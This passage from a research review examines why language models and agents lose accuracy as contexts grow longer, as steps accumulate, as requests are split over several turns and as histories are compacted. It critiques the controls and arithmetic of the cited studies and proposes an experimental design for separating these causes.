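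In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B did so without error for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems padded to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on these problems was 24.2% lower than without padding. On VarSum, the same model's accuracy started at 96% and fell by 59 percentage points within the first 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by 8. Du and colleagues report overall losses of 13.9% to 85%.

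They then removed other possible causes one at a time.

| Padding and layout | Cause that it removes | What still differs from a short prompt | Loss at 30,000 tokens, in points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Blanks between evidence and question | Meaningful text that distracts | Visible blanks; distance to the evidence | 7 to 48 |
| Blanks before both, with the evidence next to the question | Distance to the evidence | Visible blanks | up to 20 |
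| Masked tokens between evidence and question | All attention to the padding | Distance to the evidence | 7.9 to 50 |

Masking excludes the padding from the model's calculations, so the only difference from the short prompt is that the evidence and the question have positions thousands of tokens apart. The table covers only Llama and Mistral 7B, the two small open models in the study.

In one such failure, the problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 blanks before the question, the model evidently still finds the facts, since it correctly writes that x2 is 100 and that x3 is x2 plus 46. It then claims not to know the value of x2 and gives up.

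The title's claim that length alone is harmful goes slightly further than these controls support. Masking stops the model from attending to the padding, but the evidence is still far from the question. Putting the evidence next to the question removes that distance, but the model can still attend to thousands of blanks. The decline could therefore have two separate causes, distance in the first control and attention to the blanks in the second. A test with masked padding before both the evidence and the question would exclude both at once. The recitation test is also inconclusive, because a model that can recite a fact when asked may still fail to use it when solving a problem.

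Blanks affected the larger models less. GPT-4o lost nothing on VarSum and at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 to 9 points on mathematics. The range of 13.9% to 85% therefore can't describe all five models. Claude's results need particular caution. Its general-knowledge score falls from 82.2% to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it refused or answered in the wrong format. Its VarSum figures match its programming figures at every length, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

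Moving the evidence into a short prompt can recover much of the lost accuracy. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the evidence, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the recitation. When the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays, this method raised Mistral's accuracy on math problems from 35.5% to 66.7%.

### Web agents with a longer history

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, applied padding to agents that browse the live web. They split each of 56 tasks into two parts, the second depending on the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near an airport, then look for restaurants near the same airport without being told again which one. Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated browsing until the context reached between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. Each record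 gave the agent's thoughts, actions and comments at every step. A run succeeded only if the agent passed all of the task's checkpoints, which averaged 4.5 per task.

The abstract reports a drop from 40–50% without padding to less than 10% in long contexts, and Albayaydh and colleagues repeat these figures in their review. The decline varies greatly between models. GPT-4.1 fell from 44.4% to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens, while o4-mini, which reasons before it acts, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. Claude 3.7 averaged 25.1% across the padded runs.

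The padding also changed the task. Without it, the agent starts the second part where the first one ended, usually on the right website. In the padded runs, it starts on the last website of the unrelated browsing and has to find its way back. Going from no padding to 25,000 tokens therefore adds this extra navigation as well as more text, so only a comparison between padded lengths would isolate the effect of length. For o4-mini, two tables conflict on that effect. One gives an average success rate of 21.7% across lengths, almost the same as the 21.2% at the longest, which would mean that length beyond the first padding hardly mattered. The other gives an average of 33.9%, which would be consistent with a real decline.

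Albayaydh and colleagues report that the agents mostly lost track of their goal and got stuck in loops, and that outright retrieval failure mattered less. Loops were common, occurring in 44% of GPT-4.1's runs and 43% of o4-mini's. But Chung and colleagues also measured retrieval, by recording whether the agent ever returned to the right website.

| Model | Success | Right website, task failed | Never found the right website |
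|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 | 25.1% | 26.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama 4 | 17.1% | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.7% | 37.4% | 40.9% |

Retrieval failed in 77% of GPT-4.1's unsuccessful runs and in about half of Llama 4's and o4-mini's. The two accounts are compatible, since an agent that has forgotten which website it needs may well end up in a loop. In many of these runs, the agent continued the last unrelated task. For example, an agent asked for a park map of Six Flags in Mexico kept looking for restaurants on Yelp.

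An agent can also put misleading text into its own context. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recounts how Gemini 2.5 Pro spent many hours looking for tea to give a guard while playing Pokémon. The guard wants tea in the 2004 remake but lemonade in the original. Breunig uses the term context poisoning for cases like this, where an error enters the context and the model keeps returning to it.

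### Scores at up to a million tokens

Developers now mostly report results on MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model reads a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests and has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. The eight-needle version has eight such requests, so the model has to distinguish the correct reply from seven distractors.

| Model | Shorter context | Longest context |
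|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% (1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000) | 78.3% (1 million) |

The first two rows are from OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the other two are from Anthropic's documentation, as reported by allthings.how. The table is not a controlled comparison, because OpenAI reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort and leaves its competitors' cells blank. Reported scores for the same model also vary a little. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports 76% for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, against 18.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Research & Development World notes that Anthropic measured the 76% itself and that Google's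 26.3%, from the launch of Gemini 3 Pro, may not be comparable because versions of the test differ.

The older curves are out of date as estimates of where the decline begins. Small models from 2024 lost accuracy within a few thousand tokens, while GPT-6 Astra makes almost no mistakes on this test at half a million tokens. The developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems with long contexts. The other three models score 14 to 27 points lower on the longer contexts than on the shorter ones, so a decline with length is still common among 2026 models.

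A newer and generally more capable model can be worse at finding things in a long context. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the MRCR score at 256,000 tokens fell by 33 points, while the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%.

MRCR also remains a test of finding and copying text. According to CodingFleet, a secondary source, GPT-5.5 scored 74% on it at a million tokens but only 45.4% on a Graphwalks task of the same length. In Graphwalks, the model must search outward from one point in a network of linked points, which requires combining many facts. The network grows with the context, so the task also becomes harder. There are fewer independent results. Opper, a company that offers access to many models, lists an independent score of 81% for GPT-6 Astra on long-context reasoning. This is probably the long-context test that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus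 5.5 (max with fallback)* includes among the ten parts of its intelligence index. A single score cannot show how performance changes with length, but 81% is well below the near-perfect results on MRCR.

### Token count or share of the window

If performance depended on the fraction of the context window that is filled, 100,000 tokens would lower it less in a million-token window than in a 200,000-token one. If it depended on the number of tokens, a larger window would help only by allowing more text. The difference matters in practice because harnesses often use the fraction filled to decide when to compact an agent's history.

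Du and colleagues' masked runs allow a rough test because Llama's 128,000-token window is four times as large as Mistral's. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

| Task | Mistral, 7,500 tokens (23% of window) | Llama, 7,500 tokens (6%) | Llama, 30,000 tokens (23%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VarSum | 11.0 | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Mathematics | 4.8 | 3.3 | 19.6 |
| General knowledge | 7.5 | 15.9 | 21.1 |
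| Programming | 8.5 | 22.0 | 50.0 |

At similar fill (the first and last columns), Llama lost roughly three to six times as many points as Mistral, which suggests that fill doesn't determine the loss. Their losses are closer at an equal number of tokens, though Llama still lost more on three of the four tasks despite its larger window. GPT-4.1 also failed almost every web task at 150,000 tokens, only about 15% of its million-token window.

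The data therefore weakly suggest that performance depends more on the number of tokens than on the share of the window filled, but the two small models also differ in many other ways. Comparing the current leading models cannot settle the question, because their windows are all close to a million tokens. The model and the task seem to matter more than either measure. For example, in the masked runs, Llama's effective length (the longest tested length at which it keeps at least 90% of its unpadded score) is 15,000 tokens for mathematics, 3,750 for programming and less than 3,750 for the other two tasks.

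### Proposed causes

One explanation is that the model spreads its attention too thinly. To produce each new token, a language model assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and the weights add up to one. If a relevant token has a score that is higher by d than the scores of n irrelevant tokens, its weight is

e^d / (e^d + n).

With d = 8, the relevant token gets 75% of the attention among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 23% among 10,000 and 3% among 100,000. Distractors should hurt performance more than blanks, because a token that resembles the relevant one gets a higher score and so takes more of the attention. The experiments with distractors and blanks fit this explanation. But the spreading of attention over more tokens cannot be the only cause, because performance also fell in the masked runs, where the models could not attend to the padding. In programming, Llama lost more with masked tokens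 (50 points) than with blanks (19.4).

Position may explain the remaining decline. The masked runs differed from the short prompt only in the distance between the evidence and the question, and performance still fell. Models also did better with text at the beginning or end of a context, but the size and shape of the position effect depend on the test. In *Context Rot*, position made no notable difference to finding needles, but models copying a series of repeated words placed the one different word most accurately when it was near the beginning.

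Models may handle distant positions badly because they saw too few long texts in training. Du and colleagues favour this explanation, which would also account for the harm done by masking, since models have probably seen nothing like a gap of 30,000 ignored tokens in training. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It trained a version of Mistral 7B on questions whose answers depended on passages of about 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The retrained model, with the same architecture, lost much less information from the middle of its context. Longer training texts alone may not be enough, because Hsieh and colleagues found that training on longer sequences did not always improve scores on RULER.

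## Telling the effect of more steps from the effect of more text

In an ordinary run, every action adds text to the context, so the number of steps and the amount of text grow together. Mistakes add to both. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If the agent then fails, the record of the run doesn't show whether the number of steps, the amount of text or the earlier mistakes caused the failure.

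A language model handles each query afresh, so earlier steps can affect it only through what they have left in the context or in the environment, such as files that the agent has changed. If its accuracy per step declines, the earlier steps must have left too much text, misleading text or a harder problem. Experimenters can vary these one at a time.

### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total task to test execution alone. When booking a flight, planning means deciding to compare departure times, baggage rules and prices, and execution means looking up each item and combining it with the rest. The task gives the model the knowledge (a dictionary of words and their values) and the plan (the next word to look up). Models could look up values or add two numbers almost perfectly over long runs. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add given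 numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Most of the difficulty therefore came from updating the total while doing something else.

To find out why accuracy per step declines, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The model performs only one new step in each test. If the whole history is correct, any drop since turn 1 reflects the longer context, because no earlier errors can influence the model. Histories with more errors have the same number of turns and practically the same length, so any further drop must come from the errors.

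Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in that history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context contains its earlier errors.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the context grew. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors lowered their accuracy. This may be because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way. After a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation, and larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. In ordinary runs, larger models still got through more turns, probably because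 they made fewer errors to begin with.

Models that reason before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right, and their reasoning did not refer to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each turn independently.

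Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when asked to think step by step, although the researchers had to write the flawed reasoning in the history themselves, which makes this test less natural. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its context. Rechecking hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which often failed to do it correctly and sometimes made new arithmetic errors.

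Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in one reply. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could sum with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could sum no more than six. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to today's limits.

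Self-conditioning is harder to identify in real agent runs, where nobody controls the errors. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and looked for agents that repeated their mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures resembled self-conditioning in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates may be too high, since an agent may also repeat a failed action because it hasn't found a better one.

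### Keeping the steps and shortening the history

Mittal tried to separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more text by presenting the same operations to models in three ways. The operations updated account balances, reassigned variables or edited a short string, and each run had 2 to 32 operations.

| Regime | How the model receives the operations | Slope | Success at 32 operations, starting from 90% at 2 |
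|---|---|---:|---:|
| Natural | One per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 61% |
| Compressed | One per turn, with recent history and a carried-over state | −0.69 | 36% |
| Padded | All in one message | −0.40 | 65% |

Despite their name, the "padded" runs contain no filler text. The slope is the change in the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), each time the number of operations doubles. The last column applies each slope to the same invented starting point, but in the actual data the padded runs started lower than the natural ones.

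Mittal concludes that step count drives the decline, since shortening the context made the decline steeper. But removing text also removes information, and Mittal acknowledges that compression deprives the agent of its own earlier reasoning. The compressed runs therefore show that removing the history did harm, but they don't rule out that its length did harm too.

A similar change had the opposite effect in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3 12B see only its most recent turns, and the fewer turns it could see, the longer it kept the total right. The effect of a shorter history may depend on what the deleted text contained. In the running-total task, the next addition requires only the latest total, so deleting older turns removes old mistakes and nothing useful. With several bank accounts, deleting older turns also removes a balance that last changed twenty turns ago,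 unless the carried-over state records it correctly.

The contexts in Mittal's experiment were also probably too short to show much about the effect of length. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) used a comparable bookkeeping task in which 100 steps took about 5,900 tokens. At that rate, 32 operations would take about 1,900 tokens, less than 2% of a 128,000-token window.

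The single-message runs don't separate steps from text either, since each operation makes the message longer. Their slope is close to that of the natural runs, which suggests that dividing the work into turns doesn't cause the decline. But this may depend on the model. When Sinha and colleagues kept the number of additions fixed and varied how many came in each message, Qwen3 32B did worse with many short turns. Gemma3 12B did best with either the fewest or the most additions per message and failed badly in between.

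In the fourth task, which gave the study's most striking result, an agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and must inspect each one to find the next. Seven of the nine models solved every two-hop task (the text gives eight, but the table shows seven). At sixteen hops, none solved more than a third. Mittal did not run this task in the three regimes, so the drop doesn't help separate the effect of more steps from that of more text. The drop also doesn't fit a constant error rate per hop well. GPT-4o-mini solved all the four-hop tasks but only 20% of the eight-hop ones, while a constant error rate that gives 20% success at eight hops would give 45% at four. The percentages are all consistent with fifteen runs per table cell, which is a small sample. The models are also small or old by current standards, and include Claude 3 Haiku and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

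Mittal also reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and predicts that on longer jobs, agents would succeed 42% of the time at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But a reliability of 0.61 at every step would give only 2% at 8 steps (0.61^8) and practically zero at 100. The paper does not explain what was averaged. The predictions are most likely averages of separate curves for each model and task, in which a few easy tasks keep the average high. Invented reliabilities of 0.999 for a quarter of the model-task combinations, 0.95 for another quarter and 0.24 for the rest also average 0.61, and they give nearly the same predictions.

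| Steps | 0.61 raised to that power | Average over the mixture | Published prediction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 2% | 41% | 42% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 36% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 33% | 33% |
| 30 | less than 0.001% | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 23% | 24% |

If this is how the numbers arose, 42% does not describe any particular agent. In the mixture, a quarter of the combinations succeed 99% of the time at eight steps, a quarter succeed 66% of the time, and half almost never succeed. Anyone planning an eight-step job would need to know which group the job belongs to.

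### The same request in one message or several

Even a short history can do harm. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into parts that a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take a boy to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers just before the last message will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

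The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. When an instruction was split across several messages, performance was on average 39% lower, in relative terms, than when the model received the original instruction at once. Splitting an instruction also rewords it, so they included a control in which the model got all the parts as a list in a single message. Performance in the control was 95.1% of the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring was also lenient, because a conversation counted as a success as soon as any of the model's attempts was right.

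A smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini varied the number of messages from two to eight. Both models did worse with two messages than with one, and using more messages made little further difference. A constant chance of error per step would have produced a steady decline. Models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it when more information arrived.

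Laban and colleagues tested two remedies on four of the six kinds of task. In one, the user repeats the whole request in a final message. In the other, every message repeats everything the user has revealed so far.

| Score out of 100 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All parts in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One part per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One part per message, then the whole request again | 66.5 | 76.6 |
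| Every message repeats the earlier parts | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. The last message contains the complete request in both, but scores are 14 to 18 points lower when a conversation precedes it. That conversation is only a few messages long, so the amount of text is unlikely to be the cause. The model's own earlier answers are a more plausible cause, which would make this loss similar to self-conditioning.

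Reasoning did not help here. OpenAI's o3 lost 36% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 39%, about the same as the other models. The two reasoning models' replies were a third longer on average, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions. This is consistent with the running-total result. In that task, the model has everything it needs at every turn and can ignore its earlier answers, whereas a split request at first leaves out facts that reasoning can't supply.

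Much of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores on the same instruction. The gap averaged about 50 points in split conversations, more than twice as large as with single messages, while the 90th percentile fell by only 16%. A gap of about 30 points remained when the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero.

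Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The improvement from 39% to 33% may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the 33% as relative to giving all the parts in a single message, while the 39% is relative to giving the original instruction. Measured against the single message, the older models lost about 36%.

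### Losing count in repetitive work

Serval scored several abilities separately in the same run. The model, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to write how many records it had processed so far, put a short code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a random string. If the code had appeared before, it had to mark the record as a duplicate instead.

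Over 20 runs, the count was right on all 8,000 lines. Errors in the codes and sums stayed at about 0.4–0.5% per step, though the data can't rule out a doubling late in the run. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse, with the chance of a first error rising from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The later steps were harder, so this rise does not show that the model got worse at the same problem. Misses did not increase when the earlier copy was 5 or 40 records back (7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second). The added errors came from copies 150 or 300 records back, which can occur only late in a run, and from new codes that the model took for old ones.

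When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs and 63% of the lines had a wrong number, while errors in the sums and codes did not noticeably increase. The software removed the block after each step, so the added text did not accumulate, and the prompt at step 100 was only 14% longer. Without the block, the same model had counted correctly while its context grew to several times that length, so the amount of text can't explain the failure. The form or position of the block may matter, but a follow-up experiment designed to test its content and form was inconclusive.

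In another follow-up, Serval raised the count by ten in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. This differs from self-conditioning, in which old errors cause new ones. The model added one correctly every time, so all the later steps would be right by Sinha and colleagues' measure. A test that only checks whether the written count is correct would record this one mistake as a hundred mistakes.

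Reminding the model of the correct count prevented these failures. The table shows the results over 200 steps with the irrelevant block before every record.

| Text added after the block | Runs with a wrong count | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Correct count, at every step | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Neutral text of the same length, at every step | 19 of 20 | 43% |
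| Correct count, once after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

A single reminder often failed or wore off. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the right count for at least five steps, and four of those later went wrong again. The experiment covers one small model, and the reminders came from software that had the correct count. A harness can easily count processed records, but it usually has no correct record of more complicated information, such as which explanations of a bug the agent has already ruled out.

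Counting is harder for a model that doesn't write the count down. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that models lose count past a certain length, and that reasoning brought no median improvement across 77 matched pairs. The same models could handle much longer tasks when the running value had a name. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) reports a similar weakness in copying. Accuracy fell as strings got longer, but it also fell when a string of fixed length contained more repeated passages, so length was not the only cause. Repetition probably hurts because a model can easily lose its place among passages that look alike.

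Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked models to repeat one operation N times in a single reply, without tools. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. One task replaces each letter with the next in the alphabet, another adds two long numbers, and a third multiplies strings of Pauli operators, which are small matrices from quantum mechanics. An answer counts only if all of it is right. If errors were independent, success would fall as exp(−βN), the same geometric decay as r^N. In all 19 combinations of model and task, it stayed high at first and then fell more steeply. Hou and colleagues describe this as

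success = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1)),

where β₀ is the basic error rate and α is how much the error rate grows with each added operation. If α is 1, the formula reduces to geometric decay. For example, suppose β₀ is 0.001. With α = 1, success is 95% at 50 operations and 82% at 200. With α = 1.02, it is 88% at 50, 49% at 100 and almost zero at 200. Several other formulas with a sharp drop fit about as well, but they agree closely on where success falls to one half, which ranged from 7 to 344 operations. Averaging over problems of unequal difficulty makes a decline look gentler, so it can't explain a drop this steep.

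The question and the answer also get longer as the number of operations grows, so these results don't show that the number of operations alone was responsible. Hou and colleagues rule out limited context as the main cause because the replies were far shorter than the context window. That shows only that the models didn't fill the window, and Du and colleagues found that accuracy can decline long before a window is full. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so a length of 100 meant about 1,000 operations in one reply. Because β depends on the total length N, the formula doesn't show where in a reply the errors occur. Every operation in a long task, including the first, may have a higher error rate.

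Splitting the work gives better evidence. Hou and colleagues divided the Pauli strings into two or three pieces, gave the model each piece in a separate prompt, and had it combine the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which success fell to 50% rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. If the error rate per operation were constant, splitting would not help, because the number of operations stays the same. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit when it combined the results. Even when every piece was right, its final result was correct only 82% of the time with two pieces and 76% with three.

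### A two-by-two design

An experimenter can separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more text by combining few or many steps with a short or long context. Suppose the test is ten record-keeping steps of equal difficulty. In the first condition, they are the agent's first ten steps. In the second, 100,000 tokens of unrelated text come before them. In the third, they follow ninety other steps, but the harness has replaced the history with a brief, exact record of the current state. In the fourth, they follow the same ninety steps, and the harness keeps the full history, which tool output brings to 100,000 tokens.

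The next table shows invented accuracies per step on the ten test steps and what each pattern would mean.

| Few steps, short context | Few steps, long context | Many steps, short context | Many steps, long context | Interpretation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | Long tasks fail only because they offer more chances to fail |
| 99% | 95% | 99% | 95% | More text lowers accuracy, whatever its source |
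| 99% | 99% | 95% | 95% | Earlier steps left a harder problem or a damaged environment |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% | The agent's own history does harm that unrelated text does not |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 97% | The short record lacks something the agent needs |

The comparison has to use accuracy per step, because success on whole tasks would drop from 90% at 10 steps to 37% at 100 even in the first row, and that drop is easy to mistake for a decline in the agent. The third row should be rare when the short record is accurate and the test steps are equally hard, because the model then receives nearly the same prompt as in the first condition. The compressed runs in Mittal's study most resemble the last row. If the results match the fourth row, the experimenter can test whether wrong answers in the history are responsible by correcting them, as Sinha and colleagues did, and seeing whether accuracy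 recovers.

The running-total experiments come closest to this design. The first turn has few steps and a short context, the corrected history adds text without errors, the sliding window allows many steps with little text, and the ordinary runs have both. However, the experiments did not all use the same models, and the text consisted of short answers instead of tool output.

Evidence from more realistic agents is less clear. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), a paper on automated research, reports that several shorter sessions can achieve more than a single long session with the same total token budget. This fits the second or fourth row. But several sessions also mean several fresh attempts, and if the experimenter keeps the best result, some of the gain comes from that selection. In a fair comparison, each session would continue the work of the previous one.

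For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 99% to 95% between two conditions, an experimenter needs about 280 scored steps in each. To show that the drop occurs only when many steps and a long context coincide, the experimenter needs about 380 in each of the four conditions. Both estimates hold only if errors are independent. If one wrong value carries forward, as in the counting experiment, ten steps from the same run provide little more information than one, so the experimenter needs more runs.

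## What is lost when an agent's history is summarised

Compaction replaces an agent's history with a summary so that the agent can continue a job that has outgrown its context window. Afterwards, the agent's only records of its earlier work are the summary and whatever it can find in its files.

### How compaction works

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied compaction in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. After each of the model's turns, OpenCode compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold, which most harnesses set at 90–95% of the window. Once the threshold is reached, the harness prompts the model to summarise what it has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next, which technical decisions it made and why, and any "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should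 persist". The harness then opens a new context containing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.

Harnesses differ in what they carry over word for word. This procedure does not carry over the user's first message, so a rule in that message survives only if the summary repeats it. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the last two turns, each an action with its result, so the agent still has the exact text of the latest error message. Its harness compacts the history when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, which is when a 64,000-token window is about 84% full.

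Salle and colleagues compared this basic method with four variants.

| Variant | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| Clearing old tool output | Keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output and replaces the rest with a placeholder, but leaves the name and arguments of every call |
| Saving the history to disk | Writes the full history to a file before summarising and tells the agent where it is |
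| Dropping reasoning | Deletes the reasoning from all but the last ten turns before the model writes the summary |
| Smaller summariser | Has Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, write the summary |

Clearing tool output requires no extra model call, and an agent can often rerun a command to get its output back. But clearing only postpones the summary, because the agent's own messages continue to build up.

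### A decline in jumps

Compaction makes context fill a poor measure of how long an agent has been working. Suppose a session starts with 20,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window and adds 2,000 per step, and the harness compacts the context back to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 180,000. The harness then compacts after steps 80, 160 and 240, and the window is half full at steps 40, 120 and 200. Total tokens since the start and the number of compactions describe the run better.

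Compaction also changes the shape of the decline. In the same example, the agent has every early fact in its context until step 80. If each summary preserves a fact with probability 0.8, the agent has on average 80% of those facts from step 81 to step 160, 64% until step 240 and 51% after that. Each compaction also makes the context much shorter, which may help, since models tend to do worse with more text. Accuracy per step can therefore drift down between compactions and jump up or down at each one.

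Averaging over many runs hides these jumps because different runs compact at different steps. An experimenter can reveal them by aligning the runs at compaction and comparing the steps just before and after it.

### Long projects with different thresholds

Salle and colleagues tested four models on three benchmarks whose runs are long enough to trigger compaction naturally. In PaperBench, an agent reproduces a machine-learning paper from scratch. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model by training it further. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have context windows of about a million tokens, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex has one of 400,000. The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which changed the average number of compactions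 per run.

| Threshold, in tokens | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 160,000 | 4.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 | 1.0 |
| 260,000 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 380,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed with the compaction threshold. Gemini compacted too rarely for its results to be informative. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, where it matched the other models. Its ProgramBench score stayed flat across thresholds.

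Frequent compaction may partly be a result of poor performance. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse in runs with eight or more compactions, but in the runs with the most compactions it was largely repeating tests and rereading the same files. A stuck agent takes more steps and so compacts more often. The comparison between thresholds avoids this problem because the researchers set the threshold themselves. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries or have had more training in continuing from them.

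None of the variants did better than the basic method. On PaperBench, dropping the reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43, and so did having Haiku write the summaries. Haiku's summaries also lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to 0.18 but made no clear difference to the score of Opus, which comes from the same company as Haiku. Saving the history to disk did not help, possibly because an agent can't identify which missing details to look up.

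These comparisons rest on very few runs. Salle and colleagues used three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs for each setting, so a point on the PaperBench curve averages six runs and a point on the ProgramBench curve four. The scores include only runs that ended with a valid submission. For the models with million-token windows, even the highest threshold is at most 38% of the window, so the study doesn't show what happens if the history is summarised only when the window is nearly full. A higher threshold also means fewer summaries but longer contexts, and the two effects may cancel out.

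### Continuing from a tenth of the history

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested summaries more severely. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three screening runs: 79 web searches for obscure facts, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. For each task, they cut one successful run at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length and had a model shorten the history to 10% of its characters. The agent kept the original instructions word for word and continued from the cut, with no more actions than the successful run had taken after that point. They varied only the model that wrote the summary. The agent was always Claude Opus 4.8 for searches and repairs and GPT-5.5 Codex for office tasks.

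| Summariser | Search | Software | Office | All tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 (best) | 62.0% | 81.2% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Average of twelve models | 43.2% | 74.2% | 32.0% | 56.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (worst) | 31.6% | 67.7% | 8.0% | 46.0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop from 100% (three successes out of three) to 56.7% to compaction. But they report no rerun with the full history under the same action limit, which would probably also score below 100%.

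One is the selection of tasks, since some will have passed the screening by luck, as with HORIZON's base tasks. If every success rate from 0 to 100% were equally common among the candidate tasks, those with three successes would have an average success rate of 80%. The average would be higher if the agent found most tasks either very easy or nearly impossible.

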